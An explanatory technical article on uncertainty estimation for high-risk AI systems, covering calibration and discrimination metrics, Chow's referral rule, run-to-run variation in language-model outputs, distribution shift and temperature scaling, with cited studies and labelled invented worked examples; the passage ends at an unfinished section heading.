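# Uncertainty estimation for high-risk AI systems with varying outputs: the methods and why they are often neglected

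## What an uncertainty estimate is, and why outputs vary

An uncertainty estimate is a number, a distribution or a set of possible answers that accompanies an AI system's output and indicates how wrong that output may be. It matters most in high-risk uses, such as reading a medical scan, setting a drug dose or steering a car, where a wrong output can cause serious harm. Many systems report only a single answer. Systems built on language models can also give different answers to the same question.

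A label alone does not show how uncertain a prediction is. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) shows four radiographs that a neural network assessed for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each has a probability of effusion and a separate uncertainty score between 0 and 1. One clear scan has a probability of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.11, and the patient has no fluid. Another scan, a poor-quality image, has a probability of 0.48 and an uncertainty of 0.93, and the patient does have fluid. If the hospital's software printed "effusion" only when the probability passed 0.5, both patients would be labelled "no effusion". A radiologist who saw only the labels could not tell that the second scan was almost at the cut-off, and so would have no reason to look at it again.

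In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) measured how large such a doubtful group can be. They ran a model that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. The model matched the combined judgement of a panel of physicians 84.7% of the time. The researchers counted it as uncertain when its probability fell between 0.357 and 0.643. This happened on 20.8% of the images, and its accuracy on those was 59.6%. That implies an accuracy of about 91% on the remaining images. Someone who knows only the overall figure will trust the model far too much on the uncertain images and slightly too little on the rest.

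Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, found a similar pattern across several chest abnormalities. When their system withheld its output on the most uncertain radiographs, under 25% of the total, its AUROC on the remainder rose by 8% to 0.91. (AUROC is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; here it measures how well the system separates abnormal scans from normal ones.)

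The form of the estimate matters too. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a chest-scan classifier's uncertainty in different forms to a diagnostic agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a case in steps. The agent used the uncertainty only when it came as a yes-or-no warning of likely error. Raw scores did not help, but the warning cut confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings from 8.5% to 2.7%.

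### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes ends in a list of raw scores, one per class, which engineers call logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A predictive distribution is a list like this, which gives the probability of each possible outcome for one input. Confidence is the stated or computed probability that one particular output is correct. People often use the largest softmax value as the confidence.

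That reading is risky for two reasons, according to Rudner and Toner (2024) in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. First, training rewards the network mainly for correct outputs, so nothing guarantees that a prediction scored at 99.9% is safer than one scored at 95%. They acknowledge that the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes on the training data to some extent, but this does not necessarily give accurate probabilities. Second, the division in the formula forces the scores to sum to one over the available classes, so a network that reads handwritten digits cannot output "none of these" when a squashed insect covers the page. Adding such a class does not solve the problem, because developers seldom have data for everything that might belong in it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes an image classifier that mislabelled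 one photograph as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and another as "stone wall" with 87.63%.

A language model applies the same function many times over. Its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, the model computes a score for every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding procedure picks one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next position. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

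$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities is a poor measure of confidence because it reflects how likely the wording is, not whether the claim is right. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, even if it is true. Different phrasings of the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", also split the probability between them.

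### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but only the question about the word can be settled by looking up the answer.

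Chest scans are often ambiguous in themselves. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports data in which five radiologists independently labelled 500 scans. All five agreed that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was present on 32 scans and absent on 200, but they disagreed on the other 268. More such scans would teach a model how often radiologists disagree, but wouldn't make those images any clearer.

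A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a coin known to be fair and a coin about whose bias nothing is known both give heads a probability of one half, when averaged over the possible biases. Ghesu and colleagues distinguish these cases by training their network to output two amounts of evidence, $e^+$ for a finding and $e^-$ against it. The probability of the finding is $(e^+ + 1)/(e^+ + e^- + 2)$ and the uncertainty is $2/(e^+ + e^- + 2)$. With 8 units on each side, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is only 0.11, because the network was trained on many similar cases, some with the finding and some without. With 0.1 units on each side, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.91 because there is hardly any evidence.

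Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that distinguishing between causes of uncertainty may not matter when a system has to answer immediately. The distinction becomes useful when someone can postpone the decision or gather more information, because knowing the cause then helps them choose a remedy that might work.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift, however, depending on which inputs the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model receives one measurement per case and separate cleanly when it receives two. The uncertainty from the overlap is aleatoric for the one-measurement model and disappears with the second measurement, though a model with more inputs also needs more data to fit. The same could hold for the lung-failure X-rays. The physicians who set the reference labels also reviewed other clinical information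 about each patient, and adding such information to the model's inputs might resolve uncertainty that no number of images would remove.

The choice of model also moves the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a straight line fitted to curved data. The line fits poorly even with unlimited data, so some researchers count the error as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic because a curve would remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) agrees that the split often depends on the class of models, but makes an exception for radioactive decay, because its randomness follows from physical law and no richer model can remove it.

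Whether more data reduces uncertainty can depend on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the setting where the model is used would reduce the uncertainty, but one sample from elsewhere would eliminate it. Similarly, if every scan in a hospital's archive came from the same machine, another ten thousand scans from that machine might reveal nothing about how the model performs on a different one.

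The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues review experiments that compared aleatoric and epistemic estimates across a wide range of methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. They argue that the distinction is even harder to maintain for language-model agents that converse with a user, because the uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible until the agent asks what the user meant. It seems safest to treat the two terms as a guide to what might reduce the uncertainty (another input, a different source of data, a clarifying question) and to be wary of any product that reports them as fully separate measurements.

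### Why outputs differ between runs

A conventional image classifier makes no random choices after training, so the doubtful radiograph would score very nearly 0.48 on every run (one complete execution of the system on one input). The most familiar reason a language model's output varies between runs is that most decoding procedures deliberately draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

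Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but usually it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer may evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results when repeated a thousand times. It therefore rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

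A server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The low-level routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so an identical request sent at a busier moment may get slightly different scores. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference is enough to swap them, and every later token then follows from a different text.

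The laboratory tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the laboratory used rewritten routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. The fix must also be made in the server's software, so customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to install it.

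Rewording the prompt is another source of variation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the randomness of decoding from uncertainty in the input, in the model's parameters and in the token probabilities. Two paraphrases of one question can produce different token probabilities, and so different answers, even when the model and the decoding settings stay the same. In a hospital or a bank, where many people ask for the same thing in their own words, these differences in wording may matter more than rounding.

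Outputs can also vary because tools, data or models change. An assistant that consults a database can give a new answer because someone updated a record, and a search tool may return different pages than it did last week. A provider can also replace the model without changing the product's name. These are changes to the system or its input, whereas a stochastic output, in the sense used here, can differ when the same system receives the same input again. Without a record of the exact prompt, model version, decoding settings and tool results, someone trying to reproduce a failure cannot tell a random error from a fault that will recur every time.

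### Variation, error and system failure

Agreement between repeated runs of a system measures how much its outputs vary. This is different from the probability that a given output is wrong, so agreement alone does not show that an answer is right. Both quantities also differ from the failure rate of the whole system, which is the share of cases that end badly despite human checks and other safeguards.

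An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A language model extracts drug doses from hospital letters, and a tester runs it ten times on each of four letters. In letter D, the scanning software misread "micrograms" as "milligrams", so every run starts from text with the same error.

| Letter | Result of ten runs | Do the runs vary? | Share of runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct dose ten times | no | 0% |
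| B | correct dose ten times | no | 0% |
| C | correct dose six times, wrong dose four times | yes | 40% |
| D | the same wrong dose ten times | no | 100% |

The average error rate over the four letters is 35%. Suppose the hospital sends every letter with varying answers to a pharmacist, who always gets the dose right. Letter C goes to the pharmacist, and the system's failure rate falls to 25%. The remaining failures all come from letter D, for which the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so more runs will not expose the error. A simple check that rejects doses outside the drug's normal range probably would, and it would lower the system's failure rate without changing the model.

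Real systems behave this way too. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small language model's sampled answers agree but are wrong. Rudner and Toner warn that the same can happen in ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Several members may give the same incorrect answer, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Correct outputs can also differ. In the Feynman test, the completions first diverged between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", and both are true because Queens is part of New York City.

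In the lung-failure study, the model was uncertain on a fifth of the images. On those images, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. Referral, which means passing uncertain cases to a person, should therefore raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points on those images, or 2 points overall. Farzaneh and colleagues report a similar gain, from 84.7% for the model alone to 86.9% with referral. The confidence intervals of those two figures overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The benefit depends on the physicians as much as on the uncertainty estimate. If they had been no better than the model on the difficult images, referral would not have improved accuracy, however well the estimate identified those images.

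The quality of an uncertainty estimate depends on its calibration and discrimination. An estimate is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct, so that about 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the estimate ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, and researchers usually measure it by AUROC. An estimate can have one property without the other. For example, if the lung-failure model had given all 414 X-rays a confidence of 84.7%, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that set but useless for deciding which X-rays a physician should see.

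## Setting a decision rule and testing the estimate behind it

How good an uncertainty estimate must be depends on the decision that rests on it. When a system can either act on its output or refer the case to a person, the decision rule follows from two costs. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a wrong output, $R$ the cost of a referral, and $p$ the probability that the output is correct. Acting then costs $(1-p)C$ on average, because a share $1-p$ of such outputs are wrong. Referral costs $R$ every time. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)C < R$, which rearranges to

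$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 units to a wrong drug dose and 5 to a pharmacist's check. The threshold is then $1 - 5/100 = 0.95$. If an output has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the expected loss from acting on it is 1 unit, so the system should act. At 0.90 the expected loss is 10 units, so the pharmacist should check the output.

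The decision depends only on whether $p$ is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An estimate that is accurate near the threshold can therefore be useful even if it is rough elsewhere.

### Choosing the costs

Errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the penalty is 50 for missing an effusion (fluid around the lungs), 20 for a false alarm and 5 for a referral. The software should then print "no effusion" only when the probability of effusion is below 5/50, or 0.10, and "effusion" only when it is above 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. It should refer everything in between to a radiologist. With these invented penalties, the clear radiograph that scored 0.05 would need no second look, but the poor-quality one that scored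 0.48 would get one. Penalties can also vary from case to case. For example, a referral at three in the morning may carry a higher penalty than one at noon. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such variation by making the referral penalty a function of the input.

$R$ should include the mistakes of the person who takes over. If that person is right with probability $q$ and their time costs $r$, then $R = r + (1-q)C$. In the lung-failure study by Farzaneh and colleagues, physicians were right on 69.8% of the images that the model found uncertain. With $C = 100$ and $r = 5$, $R$ is about 35 and the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.65. A hospital that counted only the physicians' time would refer many images that the model was as likely to get right as the physicians were.

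Many teams cannot quantify the harm of an error, so they start from a requirement instead. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical tool that must withhold its output unless it is 99.5% certain. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.995 makes sense if a wrong output is 200 times as bad as a withheld one. The paper's other example is a factory in which fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave with a defect. This requirement limits the defect rate across all products shipped, so the threshold that meets it depends on how common defects are as well as on the uncertainty estimate.

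A team can also limit referrals to the number it can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes setting limits on the rejection rates and choosing thresholds within them, which avoids the need for exact error costs or probabilities. The limit still implies how many referrals the team will accept to catch one error, and this can be read from a curve of errors against referrals. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope at any point on this curve equals the error probability at which the system starts to refer. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, referring another 100 borderline cases catches about five errors. If a hospital goes ahead with another 100 referrals that it expects to catch only one error, it is treating an error as at least as bad as 100 referrals.

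### Why the rule needs calibration and discrimination

The rule compares $p$ with a fixed number, so it works only if $p$ is calibrated near that number. Suppose that outputs with a stated confidence of just over 0.95 are right only 85% of the time. The system acts on all of them at an average cost of $0.15 \times 100 = 15$ per output, when referral would have cost 5. Over 1,000 such outputs, the total cost is 10,000 units higher than if the system had no estimate and referred everything.

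The rule also needs discrimination, because it saves money only by treating cases differently. An invented set of ten outputs, seven correct and three wrong, illustrates both properties. Each output has three alternative confidence estimates. The constant estimate is 0.70 for every output. The other two rank the outputs in the same order, but one is overconfident and the other has been recalibrated to lower values.

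| Case | Output correct? | Constant | Overconfident | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| 6 | yes | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.60 |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 8 | yes | 0.70 | 0.970 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.70 | 0.960 | 0.30 |
| 10 | no | 0.70 | 0.940 | 0.20 |

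**Expected calibration error (ECE).** This is the most common measure of calibration in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The tester sorts $N$ outputs into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

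Here $B_s$ is a bin, $|B_s|$ is the number of outputs in it, acc is the share of those outputs that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. The constant estimate has one bin, with confidence and accuracy both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. The other two estimates are split into two bins, cases 1 to 5 and cases 6 to 10. The overconfident estimate has an average confidence of 0.997 in the upper bin, where all outputs are correct, and 0.968 in the lower bin, where 40% are correct. Its ECE is half of 0.003 plus half of 0.568, or 0.29. The recalibrated estimate has average confidences of 0.968 and 0.40 in the same bins, which gives an ECE of 0.016.

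**Brier score.** This is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant estimate scores $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. The overconfident estimate scores 0.28, nearly all of it from the three wrong outputs, and the recalibrated estimate scores 0.09.

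**AUROC.** Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, define this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Written in terms of confidence, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0)$$

and ties count as half. Seven correct and three wrong outputs make 21 pairs. The overconfident and recalibrated estimates both rank 20 of them properly, the exception being case 7 (wrong) above case 8 (correct), so both have an AUROC of 20/21, or 0.95. The constant estimate ties every pair and gets 0.5.

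**Error against answer rate.** The tester sorts the outputs from most to least confident, lets the system answer only the first $k$, and records the share of wrong outputs among them:

$$\text{error}(k/N) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - y_{(i)})$$

where $y_{(i)}$ is the outcome of the output ranked $i$. For both ranked estimates, the error is zero up to an answer rate of 60%, then 14% at 70%, 12.5% at 80%, 22% at 90% and 30% at 100%. A perfect ranking would differ only at 70%, where its error would still be zero. For the constant estimate, the choice of which outputs to answer is arbitrary, so the expected error is 30% at every rate.

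The results, with the costs of acting and referring at the 0.95 threshold, are:

| Measure | Constant | Overconfident | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Outputs acted on | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs acted on | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 50 | 205 | 30 |

The constant estimate is perfectly calibrated but useless for referral, since its loss of 50 is the same as that of sending all ten cases to a person. The overconfident estimate ranks the cases very well, but its loss is four times as high. Recalibration changes the stated values but not their order, and after it the same ranking gives the lowest loss of all the options. The example makes recalibration look better than it would in practice, because good values are easy to pick when the answers are already known. A real team would have to fit them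 on separate labelled cases.

A good AUROC therefore does not mean that a threshold on the stated probabilities is safe. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged, whether it makes the calibration excellent or terrible. Such an adjustment cannot make the constant estimate useful, because that estimate gives every case the same confidence. Rabanser (2025) likewise concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. A team choosing between the two estimates should usually start from the one that ranks better and recalibrate it.

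The Brier score combines both properties, which makes methods easier to compare but can hide which property is poor. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) breaks the score into the unavoidable spread of the outcomes, minus a reward for separating cases, plus a penalty for miscalibration. For the constant estimate, the last two terms are zero, so the score is just the spread, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Lower scores are better, so the constant estimate beats the overconfident one, which scores 0.28, even though a referral system can't use it to choose which cases to refer.

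The Brier score has an advantage over ECE because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A constant forecast, by contrast, can get a perfect ECE. But the Brier score barely distinguishes between extreme probabilities. A wrong output given a 0.999 probability of being correct adds 0.998 to the sum, and one given 0.99 adds 0.980, though the first forecast implied a tenth of the chance of error. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them more clearly (6.9 against 4.6), but Ovadia and colleagues caution that it can put too much weight on extreme probabilities.

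Real models show both faults. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a small language model that stated its own confidence answered 13.79% of mathematics questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.77. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 91%. *CALIBER* (2026) compares ways of training models to give better confidence estimates. Some of the competing methods have a slightly higher AUROC than its own but also a higher calibration error, so the choice of measure can decide which method looks best.

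### How tests mislead

ECE depends on how the outputs are binned, even when the predictions stay the same. The recalibrated estimate above has an ECE of 0.016 with two bins of five outputs, 0.116 with five bins of two, and 0.216 with every output in its own bin. Overconfident and underconfident outputs can cancel out in wide bins, while narrow bins contain so few outputs that chance looks like miscalibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that ECE is sensitive to small test sets for this reason, and also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins and the size of the test set.

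A system can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident for one group of people. Suppose that a system gives a confidence of 0.95 to 1,000 outputs, 800 for adults and 200 for children. It is right on 97.5% of the adults and 85% of the children, so 950 outputs are correct and overall calibration is perfect. At the costs above, acting on an adult's output costs 2.5 on average and acting on a child's costs 15, three times as much as referral. No overall score would reveal this, so a tester has to compute the share of correct outputs separately for each group that matters. Sicking and colleagues also point to measures of the worst cases, such as the expected tail loss, which averages over only the worst part of the distribution.

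High thresholds need far more data than most test sets contain. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-e)^n$. A tester who sees no errors can rule out a rate of $e$ with 95% confidence only if that chance is below 0.05, which takes about $3/e$ outputs. Ruling out an error rate of 5% therefore takes about 60 outputs, 0.5% takes 600, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. All of them must lie above the threshold, because outputs that the system would refer don't show how often it errs when it acts. The lung-failure study had 414 X-rays, too few to support the 99.5% requirement even if every result had been correct. Several images also came from the same patient, so there were even fewer independent cases.

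The tester must also know which outputs are correct. If 2% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect system will appear right 98% of the time, and no test with that key can confirm a threshold of 0.995. The problem is worst for language models, whose answers are free text. Liang and colleagues find that papers often don't state their criterion for correctness, label outputs in different ways, and then compare the results as if they had measured the same thing.

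One popular criterion counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, passes a cut-off. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers from a small open model. People judged about 40% of the answers marked as wrong by ROUGE to be wrong, compared with 74% of those marked as wrong by a language model acting as judge. The researchers chose a sample with many cases on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary data.

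Changing the labels changed which uncertainty method appeared to work better. On one set of questions tested by Janiak and colleagues, perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. (They report a drop of 45.9%, which is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, it is 31%.) Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, which put it well ahead of perplexity. Some other scores rose with the judge's labels, especially for the second model they tested.

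Santilli and colleagues explain why the labels can favour one method over another. Labelling errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty score only add noise, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that share a cause with the score bias the comparison. Their main example of such a cause is answer length. An answer's total probability shrinks with every token, so a method based on it gives long answers high uncertainty scores. ROUGE also gives long answers low scores, even when they are right, so the method appears to detect errors when both scores only reflect length.

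Santilli and colleagues tested seven criteria for correctness on eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty estimate under several of the word-overlap criteria, but it came last under language-model judges. Janiak and colleagues view length more favorably. They find that simple statistics of length often rival elaborate methods, though their statistics include how much the length varies, which may carry some real information. Both groups prefer a language-model judge to word overlap. Santilli and colleagues checked the criteria against 450 answers, each rated by four people, and advise others to check a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task. They also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its mistakes would then affect both the correctness labels and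 the uncertainty estimates.

A related mistake is to test the estimate on one quantity and use it for another. Trivedi and Nord (2025) stress in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that calibration holds only for the quantity on which it was established. For example, a well-calibrated probability that a scan shows fluid is not a calibrated probability that the patient needs the fluid drained.

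### Testing where the system will be used

Calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases, so an unchanged model can become miscalibrated when the population changes. The system that is right on 97.5% of adults and 85% of children at a stated confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated in the hospital where four in five patients are adults. In a hospital where four in five are children, the same outputs are right 87.5% of the time, and the expected loss from acting on them is 12.5 instead of 5. This is a mild distribution shift because the accuracy within each group stays the same. A new scanner or a new kind of question can change the accuracy within groups as well.

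Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts in 2019. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs, including ordinary photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell with every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by dividing its raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data, gave good calibration on familiar images but much worse calibration on heavily distorted ones. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles performed best under these shifts in most of the tests, but they also deteriorated.

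Artificial blur only roughly imitates a change of hospital, and the models of 2019 were small. Roschewitz and colleagues revisited the question with 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner and chest X-rays from a different population. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles again helped. But on five of the eight tasks, including the chest X-rays, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data. A team that picks the method with the lowest ECE on its own test set may therefore pick one that is less well calibrated at the next hospital.

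Language models have the same difficulty. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one variant of its method has a good ECE on familiar data but does worse than the model's raw token probabilities when moved between two sets of mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that grade other models' answers, over 1,176 transfers from one kind of task to another. Across the main group of transfers, the uncorrected Brier score on the new task ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, while a judge that always said 0.5 would score 0.25. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration on a new task using only old labels and new unlabelled cases, without assuming something about how the old and new tasks are related. Methods that guarantee an error rate, such as prediction sets, also depend on assumptions of this kind.

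A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, and recalibration cannot restore that ranking. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a language model's confidence to decide when it should look up medical literature before answering. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model was right 72.2% of the time without looking anything up, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions with ten options, it was right 14.8% of the time and the AUROC was 0.506, which is about chance. Five attempts to correct the confidence raised the AUROC to 0.507 at best. The paper describes the high AUROC as good calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, so the experiment does not show whether the stated probabilities were accurate, even on the easier questions.

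She and colleagues then tested five larger models from 2026, asking each to state its confidence. For three of them, the AUROC fell from 0.81–0.87 on the exam questions to 0.53–0.62 on the specialist ones. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already close to chance on the exam questions, at 0.542 and 0.461, so harder questions cannot explain their failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96% of the exam questions correctly, the highest share of the five, which suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable its stated confidence is. The individual figures are rough because each test had only 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight of the exam questions wrong.

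The practical result agrees with Chow's rule. When an estimate gives no information about individual cases, the best policy is the same for all of them and depends only on the average error rate and the penalty for each outcome. In the main experiment, the best confidence threshold for the specialist questions sent every question to the literature search, which raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%.

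Labelled cases from the place of use are the surest protection, and even a few can help a lot. Afrin and Shihab found that recalibration fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, whereas temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%. These rates are approximate because their test sets had only 24 items each. Sixteen labels are enough to fit one number but too few to confirm that the result is safe, because 16 correct outputs out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of 17%, more than three times what a threshold of 0.95 allows. A hospital installing such a system could start by referring every case to physicians and keeping their answers as labels. It could then let the system act alone only after about 60 independent outputs above the threshold have all proved correct, with a separate count for each group of patients that might differ.

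## Methods for classifiers and numerical predictors

An ordinary neural network classifier outputs a probability for each class. The uncertainty estimation methods that need the least computation correct these probabilities. Methods that need more computation estimate epistemic uncertainty, which a single set of probabilities cannot show. Some train or simulate several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Others measure how far an input lies from the training data.

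*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these methods into one software package and compares them on the same images. The training times give a rough idea of how much computation the methods need. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network took about 3 hours on one graphics processor and an ensemble took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in 10 classes, a single network took about 30 minutes and an ensemble about 5 hours.

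### Temperature scaling

A developer trains a network as usual and keeps back some labelled cases. The developer then finds the number $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on those cases after dividing every raw score $z_k$ by it:

$$p_T(y_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As with the temperature used in decoding, a $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Fitting one number takes very little compute, and the corrected network runs as fast as before. A hospital that sees only the probabilities from a vendor's model can also use the method by treating their logarithms as the raw scores. The logarithms differ from the true scores only by a constant, which cancels in the formula.

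Temperature scaling also preserves the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes, but it may not when there are more. Suppose that image A has a top score of 4, one other class at 2.5 and the remaining eight far below, while image B has a top score of 4 and the other nine classes at 0. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 0.82 for A and 0.86 for B, so A would be referred first. At $T = 2$ they are 0.68 and 0.45, so B would be. A team that recalibrates a classifier with many classes should therefore measure again how well confidence ranks the cases.

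Temperature scaling adds no information about whether an input is unfamiliar. If the network gives an unfamiliar image the same scores as a familiar one, both get the same correction. The fitted $T$ also works well only on inputs like those used to fit it, which is why the method did badly when Ovadia and colleagues tested it on distorted photographs.

### Splitting the uncertainty of several models

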